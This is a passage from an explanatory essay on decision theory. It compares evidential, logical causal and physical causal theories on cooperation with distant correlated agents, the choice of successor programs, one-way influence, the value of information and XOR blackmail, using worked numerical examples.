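### Cooperating with distant strangers

Even if influence over one similar agent is weak, influence over a great many might still matter. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this idea to agents in parts of the universe that we can never reach. The idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), the name used in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject.

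Oesterheld starts with a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people, chosen because they think alike, each choose whether to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if all of them take. Taking is better by $5 whatever the others do. If your giving raises by d the probability that each other player gives, your expected payoff from their choices rises by 19 × $2 × d = $38d, so an EDT agent gives when d is above about 13%. When Hofstadter tried a version on friends and colleagues, 14 took and 6 gave.

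Oesterheld thinks that correlations on Earth are usually too weak for this reasoning to matter, since people have better evidence about each other and more ordinary ways to cooperate. The argument for distant cooperation goes as follows:

1. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, and contains many civilizations that can't affect one another.
2. Some of their members think about choices like this one in much the same way as we do, so our choices are evidence about theirs.
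3. They have different goals, and some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, as we may care about theirs.
4. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals at little cost to its own.
5. If we help with their goals, we should therefore expect more of them to help with ours.

For example, suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little left where you live. You can reduce it by one more unit or produce 100 units of what distant agents value, such as art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art lives in a world full of both art and suffering. If her reasoning is like yours, your choice to produce art is evidence that she will reduce suffering.

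Oesterheld allows that 99.99% of agents might not be correlated with us at all. But if a billion agents are correlated with us, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

Numbers alone are not enough, because some of the correlated agents share our values, and their sacrifices cost us something too. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, states the condition precisely. When there are very many agents, what you do with your own resources hardly affects your total. A compromise is good for you if

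Σ p(t′) · gain(t′) ≥ p(t) · loss(t),

where p(t) is your probability that a random agent has your own values, p(t′) is your probability that it has some other values t′, gain(t′) is what you gain from each agent with values t′ that compromises, and loss(t) is what you lose from each agent with your own values that does.

Suppose there are a billion correlated agents, half of whom share your values and half of whom have different values. Each can give up 1 unit for its own values to produce 10 for the other set. If your choice to help raises each agent's probability of helping by one percentage point, 5 million more agents of the other kind produce 50 million units for you, and 5 million more of your own kind give up 5 million. You gain 45 million units, minus the 1 you gave up. You would still come out ahead if this increase in probability, d, were one in a billion, whereas Alice needed a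 d of more than 0.1 when Bob was the only other player. But if you thought that more than 10 out of every 11 agents shared your values, helping would be a mistake however many agents there were.

Your influence could also be negative, if some agents tend to do the opposite of what you do. Oesterheld thinks there are few such agents, and points out that agents can't all be one another's opposites, because if A does the opposite of B, and B does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. He measures correlation by covariance and shows that the sum of an average agent's covariances with all the others can't be lower than −1/4, but can be as high as a quarter of the number of other agents.

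An agent might hope to benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about Dennis's name, so his choice makes it more likely that each of them will adopt a rule that exempts herself.

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to take part in the cooperation. She must care about the state of the world, not only about her own acts or experiences, and she must care about regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out what she values and have the power to promote it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off. He imagines a species that can't exist under our physical laws and cares only about its own members. We can't help this species, even if its members reason exactly as we do.

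To simplify further, Treutlein assumes that there are finitely many agents, that they share a prior and follow EDT, and that each makes a single decision and sticks to it. Most of his results also assume that the value of what happens in one region doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. This holds for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not for someone who cares about average happiness.

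### What survives without evidence

Only one step of the argument depends on EDT, the step from our choice to theirs. The size of the universe, the variety of goals and the gains from exchange are the same for a causal theorist. Treutlein proves that if agents' acts are independent, the only equilibria are the ordinary *Nash equilibria*, in which each agent does best given what the others do, even when agents evaluate acts by conditional expected utility. In his model, each agent then pursues only its own values.

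A logical CDT agent can cooperate with distant agents only if their choices are downstream of its output. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an agent's goals are among the inputs to its procedure. Setting the output for one set of goals therefore affects only agents with those goals, and agents with the same goals have nothing to offer one another. On this strict reading, logical CDT rules out distant cooperation entirely.

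The agent can get around this by choosing a policy, such as "whatever my goals are, help with other goals when that produces ten times as much". *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* considers a similar policy for a game with two unequal sides: "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". Such a policy requires the agent to be updateless about which goals or side it has. Oesterheld argues that decision theories and values are largely independent, so agents with many different goals could run the same decision procedure.

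With a policy of this kind, a large universe helps logical CDT too. Suppose only one in a million of the billion agents runs exactly your procedure. That is 1,000 agents, of whom about 500 have the other set of values. If all 1,000 help, you gain 5,000 units and lose 500. The rarity of exact matches was a decisive objection when Alice had only Bob to think about, because she needed s to be above 0.1. It is much weaker here, because a very small share of a billion agents is enough. But the exact matches must still include enough agents with other values, and no one knows whether they do.

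Physical CDT recovers less cooperation. Uncertainty about which agent you are would help if you didn't know your own values. Suppose you want Alice to have money, but think you are equally likely to be Alice or Bob. Paying costs Alice $1 if you are Alice and brings her $10 if you are Bob, so her expected gain is $4.50. But people who want to exchange favors with distant strangers normally know what they value, so they can rule out being any of the agents with other values, who are the only ones worth trading with.

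Cooper and colleagues' method of treating similar agents as simulations can go further. Suppose Bob's probability of paying rises by d when Alice's rises from 0 to 1. Alice can imagine that with probability d Bob simulates her and copies the result. Under SIA, she gives herself a probability of 1/(1 + d) of being the real Alice, who loses $1 by paying, and d/(1 + d) of being the simulation, whose payment makes Bob send the real Alice $10. Paying is then worth

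(10d − 1)/(1 + d),

which is positive exactly when 10d is above 1. This is EDT's threshold, but the method takes d as given, and Alice must give some credence to being a process inside somebody whose thoughts and surroundings are unlike hers.

The advance commitments that physical CDT recommends may also cover more agents than they seem to. Oesterheld points out that if quantum events constantly split the world into branches, they create near-copies of each of us, and an agent that commits today can make all of its later copies cooperate with one another. The commitment does not bind strangers whose histories were already separate from the agent's.

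A causal theorist who isn't certain of physical CDT might cooperate as a hedge. With a 1% credence in EDT, the gain of 45 million units in the earlier example still counts for 450,000, against a certain loss of 1. Treutlein mentions such a wager. It assumes that gains and losses under the two theories can be compared on one scale, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the wager.

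### Who is right about the correlation?

All of these calculations need a value for d, and it is hard to say what would make one value correct. Alice compares how likely Bob is to pay if she pays with how likely he is to pay if she doesn't. She will do only one of these things, so she cannot test the other probability by observation.

Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same choices every time they repeated the game, the record would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice would vary. The correlation exists only in the beliefs of somebody who doesn't yet know what they will choose. If the agents are deterministic, the act that one agent doesn't choose is also mathematically impossible, so there is no fact about what the other would have done if the first had chosen it.

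Two reasonable agents can therefore disagree about whether to pay. Suppose Alice thinks d is 0.3 and Bob thinks it is 0.05. Alice expects to be 10 × 0.3 − 1 = $2 better off if she pays than if she refuses, so she pays. Bob expects to be $0.50 worse off if he pays, so he refuses. Bob ends up with $10 and Alice loses $1, though both followed EDT and neither made a mistake that the other could point out.

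Treutlein's results show how much depends on these beliefs. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of *dependency equilibria*, in which every act a player might take has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Treutlein proves that any definite plan that everyone likes at least as much as some Nash equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the players believe that if anyone departed from the plan, the others would go back to the Nash equilibrium. Departing then looks bad, so nobody does it. But the proof doesn't show that agents ought to hold those beliefs, and with other beliefs everybody defects.

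He adds that agents can't always form these beliefs before they choose. To estimate what Bob will do if she pays, Alice has to consider how Bob is estimating what she will do, and how she responds to him affects the answer.

Even agents who agree that they should cooperate may have different compromises in mind. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so that x units spent on them in one place are worth √(2x) to him. If each serves only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Here are some alternatives:

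| Rule that each follows | Alice's total | Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only your own values | 10 | 3.16 |
| Both maximize the sum of the two totals | 14 | 2 |
| Both maximize the product of the two gains | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Alice maximizes the sum, Bob the product | 12.65 | 2.92 |

Maximizing the sum leaves Bob worse off than no compromise, and the result would change if we measured his utility on a different scale. Oesterheld favors a weighted sum and discusses how to choose the weights. Treutlein agrees that an efficient compromise must maximize some weighted sum, but argues against choosing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, because this can leave some cooperators worse off than without a compromise. He thinks the rule in the third row, the *Nash bargaining solution*, could be a Schelling point. If the two pick different rules, as in the last row, Bob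 loses by cooperating even though both meant to help.

Is there a correct value of d that careful agents would converge on? Oesterheld suspects that correlations follow from a full theory of how to learn and decide, and that no simple rule exists for working them out. He grants that such a theory probably depends on a prior, but thinks it still makes sense to speak of a correct solution.

A more modest standard is to trust whichever method of producing the estimates has the better track record. Alice and Bob could each test their methods on mathematical questions with answers they can check. A logical inductor does something similar by giving successful traders more influence over its prices. If Alice and Bob could meet, they could run one inductor with both sets of traders. But success on questions about digits and primes might not carry over to questions about unchosen acts, and distant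 strangers can't compare records. A method that has learned a great deal may also have learned what Bob will do, which would leave Alice with no influence over him to estimate.

Logical causation offers one possible standard, which is whether two programs return the same output for every input. This is a definite mathematical question with the same answer for everyone, so it gives logical CDT a firm basis for cooperating with exact copies. But EDT agents already agree that d is 1 in such cases. For agents who are only similar, this standard sets the influence at zero, so Alice and Bob would agree and both would defect.

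Describing the procedure more abstractly to restore cooperation brings the disagreement back. The agent has to test its logical arrows against its own probabilities for mathematical statements, and an EDT agent gets its value of d from the same probabilities. Agents can also disagree about which node to use. If Alice thinks she and Bob share the procedure "what people like us do in games like this", while Bob thinks his output is his alone, she will pay and he won't.

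## Does the cooperation survive learning and the choice of a successor?

An agent's influence over somebody else can change over time. Alice may have some influence over Bob today and lose it tomorrow, after she learns what he did or lets somebody else decide for her. An EDT or logical CDT agent that looks ahead therefore has to consider who should make its later choices and what they should know.

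### Choosing a program that refuses to pay

In Finnveden's successor game from the first section, Alice chooses between a program that never pays and a "matching" program that can pay $1 to send Bob's side $10. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob also deploys a matching program, but that her own choice of program gives her no evidence about anything on his side. She can consistently believe both if, for example, she and Bob are strangers who think quite differently but can download the same software.

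Once deployed, a matching program that follows EDT pays. Alice's own valuation is different, because she expects Bob's side to pay half the time whichever program she deploys:

| | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the matching program | $4 | $0 |
| Value to Alice | $4 | $5 |

Alice and the program both predict that a matching program on Bob's side will pay if hers pays, but they disagree about what it will do if hers refuses. The program predicts that Bob's will refuse too. Alice thinks Bob's program would still pay if she deployed one that didn't, so she deploys the program that never pays.

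An EDT agent can therefore prefer a successor that doesn't follow EDT, not even an updateless version of EDT that uses the agent's own prior. Finnveden infers that the agent would build a successor that helps the agents its own choice was correlated with, regardless of what the successor's choices are correlated with. This can also favor cooperation. If Alice's choice of program were strong evidence about Bob's, she would want a program that paid, even if that program's decision were no evidence about what Bob's program did.

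Finnveden's post covers only EDT, but we can apply its numbers to the other two theories. A physical CDT agent can't affect Bob's side, so it also compares $4 with $5 and deploys the program that never pays.

For logical CDT, the graph needs separate nodes for the outputs of Alice's procedure, Bob's procedure and the matching program. Alice sets only the output of her own procedure, which determines which program acts for her. The matching program returns "pay" whether or not she runs it, so deploying it doesn't affect Bob's copy. She expects $4 from deploying the matching program and $5 from deploying the program that never pays, so she deploys the second. If she had deployed a matching program that itself followed logical CDT, that program would have paid, because it would have set the output it shared with Bob's copy.

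The theories give different answers when the parents are alike. Suppose Alice and Bob are exact twins choosing between a program that always pays and one that never does. Under EDT and logical CDT, choosing the program that always pays is worth $10 − $1 = $9 to Alice, since Bob chooses it too, and choosing the other is worth nothing. Under physical CDT, Alice chooses the program that never pays, for the same reason that she defects against a twin.

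If the parents are merely similar, like the two approximations of one ideal procedure in the last section, an EDT agent values the paying program at $7.20 and the other at $1.80. A logical CDT agent that cuts the arrows into its output node values them at $4 and $5. The results are:

| Connection between the parents | EDT | Logical CDT | Physical CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
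| Similar procedures | Pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| Exact twins | Pays | Pays | Never pays |

### If the programs can see each other

Finnveden's argument assumes "no prediction", which means that Alice's choice must not change her probability for anything Bob observes, apart from his own choice and its effects. For example, Bob cannot inspect her program or hear from someone who has worked out what she will do. Finnveden also assumes that the agents' choices are correlated only because they might be following similar algorithms.

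The result needs the first assumption. Suppose instead that the programs can inspect each other before they play, and that a matching program pays only if it finds another matching program. If Alice deploys one, there is a 50% chance that both sides pay, which is worth 0.5 × ($10 − $1) = $4.50. If she deploys a program that never pays, Bob's program will detect this and not pay, so she gets nothing. Alice now prefers the matching program under all three theories, including physical CDT, because her choice causally affects what Bob's program detects.

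Physical CDT gives a different answer if Bob works out which program Alice's procedure will choose before she chooses, and gives his own program the result. EDT still favors the matching program because her choice is evidence about the prediction, and logical CDT still favors it because the prediction is an effect of her procedure's output. Under physical CDT the prediction is already fixed, so she deploys the program that never pays.

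### The successor of a causal theorist

Decision theorists call the agent that physical CDT would choose to build "Son of CDT". The article *Son of CDT* on the explanatory website Arbital describes this agent as acting as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation.

In Newcomb's problem, the kind of successor the parent builds depends on when the predictor makes its prediction. If the predictor examines the successor after it is built, the parent's choice causes the prediction, so the parent builds a successor that takes one box. If the predictor examined the parent beforehand and worked out what kind of successor it would build, the parent treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. It then builds a successor that takes both boxes from this predictor, because doing so gains an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box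 contains.

An EDT or logical CDT parent would build a successor that takes one box in both cases, because the parent's choice is evidence about the earlier prediction and also determines it. However, a logical CDT parent's successor takes both boxes if the predictor relies on a trait that is correlated with the parent's output but does not depend on it.

According to *Son of CDT*, the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote code always matters. If the successor builds further agents, they also care whether a predictor's knowledge of them is downstream of that moment. A commenter on *Can you control the past*, an essay that argues against physical CDT, concludes that a CDT agent can't fully repair itself, because its new theory still neglects correlations that existed before the change. Similarly, in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, an agent that can rewrite itself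 still gives in to some forms of blackmail.

The parent's incentive depends on whether the successor's creation causally affects the prediction, not on when the prediction is made. Suppose a predictor copies the parent just before the parent writes the successor, and makes her prediction from that copy a year later. The prediction comes after the successor's creation but does not physically depend on it, so the parent has no causal reason to make the successor take one box from her.

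A CDT agent builds whatever program it expects to cause the best results, so some people doubt that its successor would follow any rule this simple. For example, if somebody rewarded programs for choosing the alphabetically first option, the agent might build a program that did so. The cooperation would still be lost, because a physical CDT parent has no reason to build a successor that gives something up for the sake of a correlation the parent can't affect.

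EDT and logical CDT agents choose their successors in the same way, except that an EDT agent's successor acts on the parent's correlations and a logical CDT agent's successor acts on the parent's logical effects. Physical CDT loses more cooperation than either because a physical CDT parent starts with less influence.

### Influence in one direction

Influence can also be unequal. Finnveden describes three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each have two buttons. Each button costs $1 to press and sends $3 to one of the other two. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 over Bob and none over Carol. Bob thinks he has an influence of 0.5 over Carol and none over Alice, and Carol thinks she has an influence of 0.5 over Alice and none over Bob.

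It might seem that Alice should pay Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But if she pays the person she can influence, this is evidence that Bob pays the person *he* can influence, which is Carol. Alice has spent $1 and expects nothing in return. If she pays Carol, who can influence her, this is evidence that Bob pays the person who can influence him, which is Alice. Paying Carol is therefore worth

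0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Bob pays Alice and Carol pays Bob for the same reason. Everyone spends $1 and receives $3, so each ends up with $2.

How could Alice influence Bob if Bob doesn't influence Alice? It can't happen under EDT if they share all their beliefs. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that Alice and Bob pay, let d(B|A) be Alice's influence on Bob, and let d(A|B) be his influence on her. As long as neither choice is certain, the definition of conditional probability gives

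d(B|A) · P(A) · (1 − P(A)) = d(A|B) · P(B) · (1 − P(B)),

since both sides equal the covariance of the two choices. If one influence is zero, so is the other. One-way influence under EDT therefore requires people to have different evidence or different priors.

In an example from Finnveden, players naturally end up with different evidence about their two neighbors. Players in a circle can each pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbor on their right, but each first learns whether that neighbor paid. A randomly chosen player starts the game and receives a made-up report. Alice has probably seen what the neighbor on her right did, so her own choice gives her little further evidence about it. She hasn't seen what the neighbor on her left will do, and that neighbor decides whether to send her money. Alice therefore has a reason to pay even though she has little influence on the neighbor who benefits,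 because her paying is evidence that the neighbor on her left will pay too.

One complication is that a player who sees a payment is in a different position from one who sees a refusal. Finnveden thinks both would probably pay. Both can make the same argument, "if I pay, the person on my left is more likely to pay", which is some reason to treat their positions as similar.

### Do logical arrows make one-way influence more natural?

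Logical CDT allows one-way influence even when everyone has the same beliefs, because its arrows have a direction. Suppose Bob's program often runs a copy of Alice's program and returns the same answer, but hers contains no part of his. The arrow then goes only from her output to his. Alice changes what she expects from Bob when she sets her output, but when Bob sets his, he cuts the incoming arrow without affecting hers. Under EDT, Bob's choice would still be evidence about Alice's because he may have copied it.

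However, the direction of the arrows also makes the circle impossible. In a circle of logical influence, Alice's output would affect Bob's, Bob's would affect Carol's, and Carol's would affect Alice's. The ordinary rules for intervention don't allow such a loop. After Alice sets her output, she has to recompute everything downstream of it, which in a loop would include the output she just set.

If we remove one arrow, the loop becomes a chain from Alice to Bob to Carol. If Carol copies Bob, he may have a reason to pay Alice. But if Carol follows logical CDT, she sees that her choice affects nobody else's, so she gains nothing by paying Bob. If she refuses to pay no matter what Bob does, his choice doesn't affect hers, so he has no reason to pay Alice, and Alice has no reason to pay either.

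Finnveden suggests that one-way influence gives people a reason to help only if it forms an infinite line or a closed circle, which may contain just two people. Oesterheld discusses the same two patterns for the related question of who can benefit whom. Logical CDT permits the infinite line because it has no loop and no last member. It also permits cooperation between exact copies, since they share one output node.

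Under EDT, none of the three players in the circle has to be mistaken, since they may have different evidence. If logical arrows have a true direction, at least one player in a circle of logical influence must be wrong. But if each player draws a graph from her own probabilities, as in *Operationalizing FDT*, all three graphs may be free of loops, and the circle is then only a disagreement between them.

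### What is worth learning

Finnveden adds three more buttons to the circle of three. Pressing one costs 10 cents and reveals whether Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Carol, or Carol influences Alice, depending on the button. Each influence is independently either complete or absent, with equal probability, so everyone starts with an estimate of 0.5. Before pressing anything, each person commits to a policy that specifies which buttons to press and how to respond.

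Suppose Alice learns whether she influences Bob, and pays Carol only if she does. This saves her an average of 50 cents. But if Bob follows the same policy, he pays Alice only when he influences Carol. Alice's choice makes a difference to Bob half of the time, and he then pays half of the time, so the policy is worth

0.5 × 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15.

Now suppose she learns whether Carol influences *her*, and pays Carol only if she does. If Bob follows the same policy, he checks whether Alice influences him. Whenever she does, he finds this out and pays her. The policy is worth

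0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90.

Alice should therefore find out who can influence her rather than whom she can influence. Learning whom she can influence wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were free, because she would then value the policy at 25 cents, while paying unconditionally is worth 50 cents.

Finnveden compares influence to demand in a market. If Alice can influence Bob, what he does matters more to her, as if she valued his goods more. A seller has to know which buyers want her goods most, but she can let other sellers find out how much she wants theirs.

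The valuations look different beside what people would receive if all three adopted the same policy:

| Policy | Value to Alice, compared with never paying | Average winnings if all three follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay the person who may influence you | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Pay her only if you influence the person who can pay you | $0.15 | $0.90 |
| Pay her only if she influences you | $0.90 | $0.90 |

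Finnveden's post does not include the last column, which follows from the payments. Information raises the value Alice sees in cooperating from $0.50 to $0.90, but lowers what everyone receives from $2 to $0.90. When everyone always pays, half of Bob's payments come in cases where Alice has no influence over him. She doesn't count those payments as a benefit of her choice, so she doesn't mind adopting a policy under which people stop making them. A defender of EDT can reply that she is right, because her choice never made those payments more likely.

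When influence is mutual, the results are closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. They can press a button that shows whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1, which they consider equally likely. Paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 in the first case and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 in the second, so paying without checking is worth −$0.10 on average. Checking and then paying only when the influence is high is worth $0.25 before subtracting the price of the button, so they should check if the button costs less than that.

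Alice and Bob don't need to agree about how likely high influence is. If Alice puts the probability at 10% and Bob still puts it at 50%, the policy is worth $0.05 to her and $0.25 to him before the cost of the button. If the button is cheap enough, both will check. At a price of 10 cents, only Bob would expect to gain, and Finnveden doubts that the two could still treat pressing it as the same choice.

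A real version of such a button could be a description of Bob's program, if Alice knows which programs she is correlated with but not which one Bob runs. It could also be further philosophical reflection, if she knows everything relevant about both programs but not which conditional probabilities to assign. Finnveden warns that such reflection involves logical or even philosophical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. A logical CDT agent could use either the description or the reflection to learn where its arrows go. If it learns that it shares an output node with Bob, it learns both that it influences him and that he influences it, whereas in the circle of three these are separate facts.

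### When it is better not to know

Much evidence leaves an agent's expected influence unchanged. Let d be Carol's influence over Alice, and let d(e) be that influence once somebody takes evidence e into account. If Carol's choice doesn't affect the probability of the evidence, then

d = Σ P(e) · d(e),

where the sum runs over the possible results. In the circle of three, for example, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Learning shows Alice when she should help Carol without reducing Carol's influence on average.

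The equation fails for Alice's own choice. If Alice already knows whether she will pay, the probability that she pays is 1 or 0 whatever Carol does, so Carol's influence seems to be zero. Finnveden therefore advises against using one's own choice, or anything it causes, to judge other people's influence over it. Under the "no prediction" assumption, all other evidence is safe to use.

The equation also fails when one person sees what the other chose. In the last section's example of two approximations, Alice's influence over Bob falls from 0.64 to zero once she sees his choice. If she looks before deciding, she will keep her dollar whatever she sees. Suppose that looking, when she knows this, is as bad a sign about Bob's choice as refusing outright. An EDT agent then values looking at $1.80 and paying without looking at $7.20, so she would pay up to $5.40 to avoid seeing his choice, even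 though seeing it is free.

An updateful agent can also learn too much about its bargaining position. Finnveden's example is a deal between two people who each have a 50% chance of gaining power. Suppose a fair coin gives one of two exact twins the power to pay $1 and send the other $10. Before either learns the result, a policy of paying if you win the toss is worth

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

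to an EDT agent. The winner, once she knows that she has won, has no reason to pay, because her twin can't do anything for her. If she can't bind herself to pay, she would give up as much as $4.50 to make the decision before she hears the result.

An updateful logical CDT agent has the same problem. Before the twins hear the result, they have the same input, so setting the output for that input changes what both do, and the policy is worth $4.50. Afterwards, only the winner has the input "I won", and setting the output for that input to "pay" just costs her $1. Versions of the theory in which the agent forgets whatever is downstream of the output do not help, because the coin isn't downstream.

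Learning can also end logical influence more abruptly than evidential influence. For an EDT agent, the effect of any new observation is a matter of degree. *Can you control the past* considers a copy who wears a red hat while you wear a blue one. Your inputs differ, but your choice is probably still strong evidence about the copy's. A light showing that the copy has already chosen seems more likely to weaken the connection, because people may reason differently when they know the other person has already chosen.

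Whether a logical CDT agent still cooperates after learning something depends on how we describe its procedure. Suppose the exact twins in the $1 and $10 game can each read a different newspaper, neither of which mentions the game, before deciding whether to pay. If everything they have read is part of the input, then reading gives them different inputs. Setting one twin's output no longer sets the other's, so both refuse. If neither reads anything, each gets $9. The twins still have the same input when they decide whether to read, so setting the output of that decision affects both of them. An updateful logical CDT agent would therefore pay up to $9 to avoid reading an irrelevant paper. An EDT agent would lose much less by reading, because its choice would still be good evidence about its twin's.

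Describing the input in less detail would remove this problem. So would choosing a single policy for everything the agent might read, as an updateless agent does. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* writes FDT in this form, with a procedure that returns a policy and then applies it to whatever the agent observes.

Finnveden gives two further reasons to avoid information. The first is that knowledge may make agents with opposed values more effective, which matters if your decision to learn is evidence that they will learn too. Finnveden worries about this mainly when learning also upsets correlations or deals. This reason applies to logical CDT only if the other agents' choices to learn are downstream of yours. The second is that people may observe that agents like you seek information in such situations, and respond in ways you dislike. This reason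 can apply even to physical CDT, if those people have seen what you did.

An updateful EDT agent will still sometimes seek evidence about correlations. Suppose Alice can press a button today to get evidence about whether Carol influences her choices, and must decide tomorrow whether to help Carol. Today, Alice wants to help Carol only if Carol influences today's choice, but tomorrow she will help only if Carol influences tomorrow's choice. If the button is informative about both, Alice has a reason to press it. If it is informative only about today's choice, she won't act on the evidence tomorrow. If it is informative only about tomorrow's choice, today's Alice doesn't want her later self to act on it.

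## Where do logical causal and evidential theories still disagree, and can the disagreement be exploited?

In the cases so far, EDT agents have mostly acted on correlations between their own choices and those of other agents. An act can also be evidence about things nobody chooses, such as whether a house has termites. Critics who accuse EDT of paying for good news usually rely on such cases. Logical CDT should treat these cases differently, since the presence of termites does not depend on anyone's decision procedure.

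### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theories on a problem called XOR ("exclusive or") blackmail. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies or makes mistakes finds out whether the rumor is true and works out whether you would pay her $1,000 if she sent you a letter explaining what she is doing. You receive the letter, which she sends only if either you have termites or you would pay, but not both.

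An updateful EDT agent takes the letter as given. If it pays, it can't have termites, so it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, it must have termites, so it loses $1,000,000. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether it has termites.

An updateless EDT agent compares policies using its prior. Suppose it thought there was a 10% chance of termites. If its policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound, and the expected loss is

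0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900.

If the agent's policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when the house has termites. The expected loss is then 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, so it refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT gives the same two figures. The output for the input "I have received the letter" affects the prediction, and so whether the letter comes, but not the termites. However, a logical CDT agent pays if it keeps the letter as evidence. The letter is an effect of both the termites and the agent's output, so an agent that sets its output to "pay" and still takes the letter as given must conclude that the house is sound.

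| | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, updateful | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| Logical CDT, keeping the letter as evidence | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pays |
| EDT, updateless | $100,900 | $100,000 | Refuses |
| Logical CDT, using the prior | $100,900 | $100,000 | Refuses |

The disagreement here comes entirely from whether the agent updates on the letter. Cutting the arrows into the agent's output makes no difference, because nothing upstream of the output is connected to termites. A physical CDT agent does update on the letter but still refuses to pay, because the letter arrived before the act and is not one of its effects. Whatever probability the agent assigns to termites, paying costs it an extra $1,000.

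If the predictor approaches 1,000 updateful EDT agents and 100 of them have termites, the other 900 each send her $1,000. Before any letter arrived, each agent would have paid up to $900 to bind itself to refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore list XOR blackmail with Parfit's hitchhiker as a case where EDT recommends one thing before an observation and another after it.

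The losses can be much larger. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI system trades stocks and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system asks for $100 million on the same terms as in the letter. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. A policy of paying raises the expected cost by 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million.

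### Paying to see more red lights

Isaacs and Levinstein constructed a case without an infallible predictor, which a defender of EDT might blame for these results. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. He then sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with a probability of 90% on tails and 10% on heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between the rounds, and he is sure that he will make the same choice each time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

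If John doesn't pay, he can expect 1.8 red lights on tails and 0.2 on heads, so seeing red gives tails a probability of 90%. If he pays, the second light is red whenever the first one was. He can then expect 0.9 + 0.99 = 1.89 red lights on tails and 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29 on heads. Red now gives tails a probability of only

1.89 / (1.89 + 0.29) = 86.7%.

Paying lowers his probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points and costs him at most $2. An EDT agent therefore pays if torture is worse for it than losing about $60. Yet the kidnappers torture payers just as often as non-payers. Payers just see red lights more often, so each red light is weaker evidence of torture.

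These figures weight each possibility by the number of red lights, as SIA does. Minimal-reference-class updating gives tails a probability of 83.9% whether or not John pays, so he keeps his dollar. But Isaacs and Levinstein modify the case so that one light is bright and the other dim, in a random order, and John never has the same experience twice. Both rules then give 90% and 86.7%, and the EDT agent pays again. It refuses only if it keeps its prior, which gives tails a 50% chance whatever John does. Physical CDT and FDT also refuse.

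### A proof instead of a letter

Now suppose that nobody sends you anything. Early in your life, before you have heard of updatelessness, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn a $10 bill, but not both. Burning the bill is not a logical cause of your survival. We count death as a loss of $1,000,000, and before you found the proof, you gave dying soon a probability of 1%.

An EDT agent that accepts the proof expects to lose $10 if it burns the bill and $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so it burns the bill. Refusing to update on observations won't stop it, because the proof is a logical argument, not an observation. An EDT agent with the earlier patch for double counting therefore refuses to pay for the letter but burns the bill.

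The agent could also refuse to update on proofs. Whether this helps depends on why the proved statement is true. If the agent's health and choice are separate facts that happen to fit the statement, the proof works like the letter, because people who would burn the bill can find such a proof only when they are healthy, and people who would keep it can find one only when they are dying. Under the prior, a policy of burning costs an average of 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 and saves nobody, so the agent keeps the bill.

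But the same premises might determine both your health and your choice. Burning the bill is then a good sign even under a prior that ignores the proof, as long as that prior reflects the connection. An EDT agent therefore burns the bill, no matter how updateless it is. A logical CDT agent cuts the arrows from the premises to its output and sets aside the proved statement, which is partly about that output. It then assigns a 1% probability to dying whether it burns the bill or keeps it. The expected cost is $10,010 for burning the bill and $10,000 for keeping it, so the agent keeps it.

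An evidential theorist can point out that everyone who finds a valid proof of this kind and burns the bill survives, while everyone who keeps it dies. A logical CDT agent can infer its own death from its decision to keep the bill. A defender of logical CDT replies that the people who burned the bill would have lived anyway. This reply needs an account of which logical facts depend on which others, because the proof establishes only that burning and dying exclude each other. If your survival depended on your decision, logical CDT would recommend burning the bill too.

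### Smoking and the tickle defense

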